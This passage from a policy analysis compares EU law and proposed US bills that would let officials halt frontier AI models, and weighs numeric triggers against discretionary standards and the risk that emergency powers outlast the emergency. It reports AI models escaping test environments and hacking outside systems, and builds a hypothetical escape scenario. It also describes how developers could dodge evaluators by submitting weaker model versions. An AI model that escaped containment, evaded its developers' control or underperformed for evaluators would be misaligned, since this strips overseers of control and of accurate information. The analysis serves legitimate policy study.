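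The Commission may still learn about a model early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer that intends to sell in Europe has to consider risk from that point. The Commission might therefore have good evidence about a dangerous training run but no power to halt it. If the developer gave up its European sales, even the threat of a recall would no longer put pressure on it.

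Developers' duties under these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Regulation may already be affecting what Europeans can use. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU compared with the United States, and 7 per cent in the UK.

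The EU also has a general emergency power in Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. On a proposal from the Commission, the Council can adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when supplies of some product run severely short. The European Parliament does not vote. The Council used the article in 2022 to cap electricity producers' revenues during the energy crisis, which shows that it can bind private companies directly. It used the article again in December 2025 to keep Russian central bank assets frozen. Article 122 sets no standard of proof and does not require harm to be imminent. But it concerns the economy and solidarity between member states, so the Council could most plausibly use it after an AI-enabled attack had shut down banks or power grids. To halt a training run, the Council would have to describe a danger to public safety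 as an economic difficulty, and a qualified majority of member states would have to agree.

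## Who could order a stop, and on what proof, under proposed US laws

No US statute clearly lets an official halt the training of a frontier model, but by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several that would. Most of these bills followed a summer in which AI models escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. A new law could supply the clear wording that the Supreme Court found missing when it struck down the eviction ban and the tariffs. The bills differ on who could order a halt, how close the danger must be, and whether a judge must approve the order first.

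### Where the proposals stand

None of the proposals is law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a "kill switch" bill on 23 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers of the most powerful models would have to include a way to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. One of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so Congress would leave officials to define much of the trigger.

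Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, as Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

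By early December, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

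The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI. Anthropic's draft is a company proposal that *Politico* obtained and published on 16 October. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text by mid-September.

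House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point that the sponsors' statements and press accounts do not settle.

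| Proposal | Who orders a stop | Trigger | Proof | Court | Duration | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House kill switch bill | Homeland Security | Emergencies including loss of control; CISA defines the incidents | — | — | — | Operation of a model |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | After a final order | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Development, release and internal use |
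| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator, by withholding approval | No emergency needed | — | — | Until approval | Release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | "Serious and immediate danger" | — | — | — | Release; tests also come before internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Judge decides "without deference" | Before | — | Release and use |
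| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by a ban | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | — | — | Lasting ban, plus a temporary pause on advanced AI | Development |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so officials could keep a model off the market without proving an emergency. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, a statute would at least give developers published rules, which the secret review framework of August does not.

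Under the Sanders and Casar bill, Congress itself would decide that a kind of AI is too dangerous to build. A developer could then dispute only whether its model fits the bill's definition, so the scope of that definition would matter a great deal. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

### The FRONTIER Act's two-stage order

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed answer to the question of proof. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The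 model must do so in one of three ways:

- it helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in ways not publicly available;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk need only be "present or impending" to count as "imminent". The injury itself could come much later, as under the hazardous-waste law in *Meghrig*. The trigger is therefore much looser than the ordinary meaning of "imminent", although the secretary must still tie the risk to a particular model.

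The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving it, and a decision would be due within another thirty days. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the information he had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

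The bill does not define "adequate evidence." Federal contracting rules use the same phrase as the standard for suspending a supplier, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than showing something is more likely than not. If courts adopted that meaning, a credible test result could be enough.

To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful.

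The main weakness of this design is that no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If he let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a judge might never review his evidence. The bill preserves claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that he misused a valid power. An example of such misuse would be punishing a company for criticism, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

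The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not have stopped the export-control order of June 2026, because Lutnick justified it by saying that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A developer that received a similar letter would have to show that the real reason was the danger of the model itself.

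A company that violated an order could face a civil penalty of $10 million a day. That is about 6 per cent of daily revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion, so the bill's criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

### Anthropic's draft: convincing a judge first

Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same measure of harm as the FRONTIER Act but would leave the decision to a court. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The wording resembles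 that of California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't give any official the power to halt a model.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

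The department would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington and make its own detailed case, because it could not order a stop itself (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other agency could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

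This is far stricter than the review that agency orders normally receive. A judge who thought the department's conclusion reasonable but probably wrong would have to refuse the order. Unless the draft set a different standard of proof, the usual civil standard would presumably apply. The department would then have to show that the risk more likely than not met the definition, which would not require showing that a disaster was more likely than not.

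Federal product-safety law also makes officials go to court first, whereas the Mine Act lets inspectors act on their own authority.

### The SAFE AI Act draft: stopping the model first

The SAFE AI Act draft is closer to the mining law. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the act passed. Jacobs describes a "targeted" authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her description sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. In the statement, the sponsors also promise due process but do not say how soon a company would get a hearing or what the secretary would have to prove there.

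The rest of the draft would give the secretary much better evidence. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

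Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Until then, the secretary could use the emergency power to halt a model but would have no evaluators in the laboratory to judge whether a halt was justified. He would rely on voluntary testing, reports from the company and its rivals, and whatever intelligence agencies knew, much as Lutnick did in June.

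### One escape under five of the proposals

Suppose a developer's staff use an unreleased model for research. On a Monday, the model escapes from a test environment and does $3 million of damage to a supplier's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the staff regain control that night. On Friday, an outside evaluator finishes an assessment in which the model took over a simulated hospital network in four of ten attempts. The developer says it has fixed the gap in its containment and wants to keep using the model.

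Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator might report to the Commerce Department by the following Monday. The department's lawyers would then have to persuade a judge that another escape could cause more than $1 billion in damage, over 300 times the actual loss, or seriously injure more than 50 people. The hospital test would help their case, but the developer would dispute whether real hospitals were as vulnerable as the simulation and would describe how it had repaired the problem. If the department filed its petition ten days after the escape and the judge took 17 days, as the California court did in granting Anthropic's injunction, the order would come on day 27. A judge can sometimes grant a temporary order sooner, but otherwise the staff could keep using the model until then.

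Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the secretary could probably halt the model on Friday, because an escape and a bad test result are good evidence of a serious danger. The developer's best argument would be that the danger was no longer immediate because it had repaired the containment, but the model would be switched off while it made that case. The halt would have prevented a second escape if the repair was faulty, but would have delayed the developer's research unnecessarily if the repair was sound.

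The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary order a halt that Friday, under a provisional order. If the developer asked for a hearing the next day, a decision would be due within about a month, and the secretary would need a final order to continue the halt much beyond that. To issue one, he would have to connect the model to the same $1 billion or 50 people as in Anthropic's draft. But the halt would already have been in effect, and a court would later ask only whether his conclusion was reasonable.

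Homeland Security might act even sooner under the kill switch bill, which specifically covers loss of control. But by Tuesday the developer could say the emergency was over, and CISA might have written its rules to exclude unreleased models. The MONITOR Act requires approval for releases, so it would keep the model off the market but might not end its use for research.

Suppose the government had no escape or alarming test to point to, only METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. That evidence would meet the same objection as under existing law, because it does not show that a particular model is dangerous. The department would almost certainly lose under Anthropic's draft, and the secretary would have trouble under the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct a Commerce Department testing center to track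 how far AI systems research and develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. This monitoring would improve the government's evidence about acceleration but would not give anyone the power to act on it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

AI safety advocates attacked the draft as soon as *Politico* published it. Hashim writes that it would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. This is persuasive for releases, because the June order took two models offline within hours and the draft would replace that kind of action with a lawsuit. It is less persuasive for training runs inside the United States. Probably no existing law allows an official to halt one, so the draft would give the government a new power if it lets a judge suspend development.

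Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm an order would do, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because the judge would weigh the harm of an order only after finding a risk of mass injury or enormous damage. In a close case, though, the developer's lawyers would quote the one-sided wording.

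Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made what may be the more serious criticism, that evaluators could certify themselves. He expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department would need strong evidence to persuade a judge who owed it no deference, and lenient auditors would not supply it. A demanding standard of proof would be easier to defend if the draft also gave the government a reliable way to meet it.

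Anthropic's draft also fell short of what many advocacy groups had already requested. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of strong state laws. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for models or evaluators, and it would override some state laws. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

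An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim reports no promise to change the rule against deference.

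Anthropic has an obvious interest in making itself hard to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. But its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026 gave it good reason to distrust official findings, and Hashim calls the executive branch "capricious". Requiring officials to prove their case to an independent judge is a reasonable response to that experience, but the experience does not explain why the draft also prevents the department from setting standards for auditors.

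### The dispute over emergency halts

The SAFE AI Act draft would give more power to the office that sent the June letter. Its trigger is stricter than the "unacceptable risk" in the export rules because the danger must be immediate, but a secretary could still abuse it or act on a misunderstanding. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes kill switch proposals for leaving it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The draft specifies who decides, but it will have to define "serious and immediate danger" much more precisely to settle the other two questions.

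The Trump administration has argued more broadly that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness in AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replied in support of the House bill that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. He has a point if customers would avoid AI systems that nobody can stop, but a shutdown power does not help a developer that officials halt by mistake while its competitors keep working.

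Jacobs and her co-sponsors respond to the fear of abuse by calling the authority targeted and promising due process. They were still asking for comments on the text in November, so they have time to back those promises with specific deadlines. For example, they could let the secretary halt a model for ten days and require a judge's independent approval for anything longer. In the example of the escaped model, officials could have ordered an immediate halt but could not have extended it past ten days on their own. But ten days would help little unless someone could test the developer's repair in that time, and under the current draft the government's evaluators might not be in place for another 18 months.

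## Numeric triggers and discretionary standards

Congress could replace the phrase "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act draft with a more precise numeric threshold, so that an official could act as soon as a measurement crossed it. A numeric trigger is quick to apply and hard to reinterpret, but it stays fixed when the facts behind it change. A discretionary standard such as "unacceptable risk" can adapt to new facts, though it invites disputes like the one over the June export-control order. Governments already use numeric thresholds in AI law, almost always to require developers to report something rather than to stop them.

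### When a number is worth writing

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), comparing a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at "excessive" speed. If the legislature sets a number, it has to work out in advance how fast is too fast, whereas a court does so after the event if the law bans "excessive" speed. A number therefore takes more work to write and less to apply. The extra work is worthwhile when the same situation arises thousands of times, as speeding does.

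Kaplow's reasoning seems to favour a standard for stop orders against AI developers, because such orders would be rare. But in an emergency, saving time matters more than saving effort. Suppose officials need a year to settle on a number and a day to apply it, while a standard takes three months of argument each time. For a single emergency, the standard takes less work overall, but a number settled in advance lets officials decide on the first day.

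A numeric trigger also makes it harder to punish a company under a pretext, because every developer can check whether it has crossed the threshold. This protection disappears if officials can choose the method of measurement.

### What the numbers in AI law set off

The most common numeric trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. European law uses 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and American laws mostly use 10²⁶. A developer with 60,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about five days and the American one in about seven weeks.

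| Law | Number | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since rescinded) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | Duties to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | A public report at release, and reports of critical safety incidents |
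| SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Also a published safety framework, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same two numbers as SB 53 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

None of these numeric triggers halts a model. Illinois has since joined California and New York with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed at only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's legislature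 had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the RAISE Act dropped the ban.

California and New York also use numbers to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for, with the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, and notes that only the state laws require the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used one model in forty attacks that each destroyed $30 million of property, the $1.2 billion total could count under the federal draft but not under the state laws.

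The revenue thresholds exist to spare small companies, which are presumed unlikely to be dangerous, but a well-funded laboratory can be dangerous without selling anything. A LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which could avoid the heavier duties in one federal proposal because it has no revenue. Under SB 53, such a laboratory would have to report critical incidents, but if it never released a model, it would not have to publish anything about how it managed the risks. The federal draft's lower threshold of $50 million would not close this gap and might widen it, because the draft applies the revenue test to every frontier developer, not only to large ones.

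### Why training computation is a weakening measure

Legislators chose computation because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that it had been falling roughly threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. If a legislature set its threshold at 10²⁶ to catch models with that ability and reviewed it three years later, the threshold would by then be 27 times too high.

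Models below the thresholds already perform very well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on its base model V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost under $6 million, and later that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

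Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, competed with leading American models on several tests. The same rule of thumb gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for its pretraining. Anthropic said a later model in the series, K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If K2.7 took a similar amount of computation, neither threshold would have covered a model with the ability that worried officials in June.

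The threshold can also cover too many models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, a level that GPT-4 had been the first to reach two years earlier. As chips get cheaper, more models that nobody considers dangerous will exceed the threshold. Training computation also doesn't reliably rank the most advanced models by capability. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found larger gains in the later stages of training.

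These problems are a reason to update the number and to attach only modest consequences to it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised legislators to combine computation with other measures and to be ready to replace computation as a measure, not just change the number.

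### Limits on acceleration

Two proposals from November 2026 aim to limit the speed of AI progress. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Recommendations announced in California include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

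Both ideas depend on measurements that are much less exact than a count of operations. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was so uncertain that, if the legal limit had been a doubling, neither Anthropic nor the government could have told whether the company was complying. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, whose audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist.

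Someone with access to internal data also has to measure capability. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the embedded government evaluators could do it, while California plans to rely on independent testers. Either group would have to test the developer's best model, not just the one the developer chooses to present. If the limit were ten points a quarter on some capability index, a developer whose newest model had gained sixteen could submit a less finished version that had gained ten, then report the other six the next quarter. The developer would appear to stay within the limit while its researchers worked with the full model for three months.

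A developer could avoid California's definition more simply by having an employee approve each design change that a model proposes, so that no successor was created without human input. An employee who approved 200 changes in a working day would spend about two minutes on each. A useful cap would have to specify how much the human must understand or decide, which would again require officials to apply a discretionary standard.

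Limits on inputs are easier to measure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes them from safety gates, which a developer must pass before continuing, and from speed limits on progress itself. He warns that input limits are easy to game. One reason is that automated research does not look like training. A model that writes and tests research code is running, as it is when it answers a customer, rather than being trained. A law that capped the share of chips used for training could therefore leave that work unrestricted.

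Officials could instead set the trigger at a capability level. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Officials need one good test to check whether a model has reached a level, but to measure a rate of improvement they need a series of tests that stay comparable as models change.

A waiting period is the easiest numeric limit to check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each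 model helped to build the next, and a 14-day wait about 26. But neither limits how much better each generation may be. A developer could also start the wait early by declaring an unfinished version to be the new model, or avoid it by calling every improvement an update to the old one.

### Closing banks at 2 per cent

US law has used a numeric trigger to close banks for more than thirty years. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress took away much of the regulators' discretion. If a bank's tangible equity, roughly the owners' money, falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the regulator has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or a similar procedure. The regulator may take a different action only if it documents why that would work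 better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agrees.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in 2011. The law's capital triggers begin well above 2 per cent, with milder measures, and regulators had used them ten times as often after the financial crisis began as before. Yet every bank that failed after going through the procedure for lack of capital had cost the insurance fund money, and the losses were about as large, as a share of assets, as at failed banks that had never gone through it. The auditors blamed the reliance on capital, which falls only after a bank records its losses, when other signs of trouble had appeared earlier. They recommended adding triggers that did not depend on capital alone.

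The audit does not prove that discretion would have worked better, since discretion had failed in the 1980s. Regulators also told the auditors that the triggers pushed banks to raise capital and helped with orderly closures.

Silicon Valley Bank never came near the 2 per cent threshold. It counted as well capitalised, the highest category, shortly before regulators closed it on 10 March 2023. At the end of 2022, its parent company had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it exclude those losses from its capital. On 8 March it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when the bank closed, so the 90-day period never began.

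Officials could have acted earlier without the number, because bank supervisors also have broad discretionary powers. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses at the bank but had not pushed hard enough to have them corrected. They may have found it harder to insist on fixes while the official ratio looked healthy.

An AI growth limit that counted only released models could mislead officials in the same way. The model that mattered most, the developer's most capable unreleased one, would be missing from the figures, as the losses on the bank's bonds were.

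### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have had more success with automatic halts. Except late in the day, American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and no official had to find that there was an emergency.

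The rule works because the index is public, so nobody can hide a fall, and because a mistaken halt lasts only 15 minutes. A halt to AI training would last far longer, and no public index measures how dangerous a model is from minute to minute.

Exchanges have also chosen bad numbers. The triggers for their first trading halts, introduced after the crash of 1987, were set in points on the Dow Jones index. The lower trigger, a fall of 250 points, was then about 12 per cent. The exchanges raised the triggers as share prices grew, but not by enough. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 554 points, only about 7 per cent, closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A computation threshold resembles the old points system, because 10²⁶ operations becomes less significant each year. A threshold set relative to the best current models would work like a percentage, but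 officials would then have to measure capability.

A known threshold can also change behaviour as people approach it. In January 2016 China began pausing stock trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closing it for the day at 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the system that week. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped. A developer close to a growth limit might similarly hurry to finish a model before officials could measure it.

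### A number first, then judgement

Several laws and bills combine the two approaches by using a number to start a process that an official completes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations belongs in the systemic-risk category, but the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the category because of its abilities or its number of users. In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would use a computation threshold to decide which models must go through a government evaluation before deployment.

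A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used a number to define its middle tier and judgement to define the next. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* that an AI model would fall into the middle tier if its final training run took 10²⁴ operations, a threshold he thought too low. It would move to the higher tier if it had an ability that could pose major security risks or was close to the frontier of development. That second test adjusts to technical progress without an amendment, as the percentage rule adjusts to share prices.

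The same design would suit a trend-based warning. Suppose a law gave a developer ten days to hand over its test results and explain the change once independent evaluators estimated its rate of progress at more than twice its 2025 level. The commerce secretary would then have ten days to decide whether there was a serious and immediate danger. An estimate as uncertain as METR's would be good enough, because a mistake would create some paperwork for the developer but wouldn't stop a training run.

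Congress could go further and require a developer that crosses the threshold to show that it can continue safely. This would put the burden of proof on the side with most of the evidence. But there is no agreed proof of safety, so an open-ended duty could turn the threshold into an indefinite ban. The law would have to specify what evidence is enough. For example, it might require that the model fail in every attempt to escape a specified test environment while government evaluators watch, and that the developer fix any weakness the evaluators find.

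A stronger version, based on bank law, would halt a company's work once it crossed the threshold, unless the secretary gave written reasons against a halt and a second agency agreed. Officials would have to justify doing nothing, which bank regulators in the 1980s seldom had to do. The rule would need a reliable measurement, because an error would stop a company's work by default. Officials can already measure computation and count days fairly well, but neither measures danger.

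## Democratic justification, the ratchet effect and higher thresholds

A legislature that could measure danger reliably would still have to decide how much danger justifies a halt. That depends partly on how much harm a wrongful halt would do. Critics of emergency powers say officials overlook one of the largest harms, which is that governments tend to keep such powers after the emergency. If the critics are right, the law should require more evidence before anyone may act. But a government can also reduce that harm by making the power hard to keep, and then it can reasonably act on less evidence.

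### Why a government may need more evidence than a company

The AI Security Institute could admit it was "highly uncertain" when it warned Burnham that AI could outpace human control, because a warning forces nobody to do anything. A scientist whose warning proves wrong can publish a correction. A company can also act on weak evidence if it restricts only itself. Anthropic, for example, adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one, and it did not have to prove to anybody that the wait was necessary.

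A minister who orders a halt makes other people bear the consequences of that judgement, and owes them reasons that they, the courts and the voters can examine. The minister also governs people who disagree about AI, so those reasons must persuade more than just the people who already fear it.

False alarms also hurt officials politically. If officials halt a training run and no disaster follows, everyone can see the idle chips, but nobody can tell whether the halt prevented anything. This gives elected officials a reason to wait. After a disaster, the incentive reverses. In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2004) argued that a government must visibly act to calm the public, and that politicians will exploit the panic to impose lasting restrictions. Elected officials may therefore demand too much evidence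 before the first disaster and accept too little after it.

### The ratchet argument

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of lasting emergency powers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows quickly during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its old size. This is called the ratchet effect, after a toothed wheel that turns only one way.

Higgs summarises the mechanisms behind the ratchet effect in an article for Econlib, an economics website. Wartime powers survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, which encourage government to grow further in peacetime. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change what people expect of government. Many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 accepted it after fifteen years of depression and war, and in 1946 Congress permanently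 committed the federal government to managing the economy.

Self-interest also contributes to the ratchet. Higgs argues in the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that opportunists inside and outside government create the ratchet by pursuing their own aims at each phase of a crisis. For instance, an agency that has hired staff for an emergency programme has a reason to find the programme new work. But the F. A. Hayek Program at George Mason University stresses that, in Higgs's theory, a crisis alone does not expand government permanently, because the prevailing ideology may check its growth.

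Later writers have extended the theory to rival states. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes a study of American and Chinese policy since the 1970s in which each government's expansion served as a crisis for the other, leaving both less room to scale back. AI controls could follow that pattern if China responded to an American restriction and officials then cited that response as a reason to keep the restriction.

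### Why Posner and Vermeule doubt it

In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply to civil libertarians who had used the ratchet argument after September 11. They object that the theory has no mechanism to explain why constitutional powers would rise but not fall, and that it assumes people agree to emergency changes without foreseeing that the changes will last. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights may have grown as well.

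Higgs's own figures partly support both sides. British government spending rose from 12.7 per cent of GDP in 1913 to 26.2 per cent in 1920, and was higher still in every later year he lists. Spending in Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, barely changed between 1913 and 1920, yet by 1996 it had reached 64.1 per cent of GDP, compared with 43 per cent in Britain. War explains when British government spending grew much better than it explains how large European governments eventually became.

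Legislatures also take powers back. In 1950 Congress authorised the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs during an internal security emergency, and in 1971 it repealed the law. Ackerman writes that President Bush therefore had no statute to rely on when he detained American citizens as "enemy combatants" after September 11.

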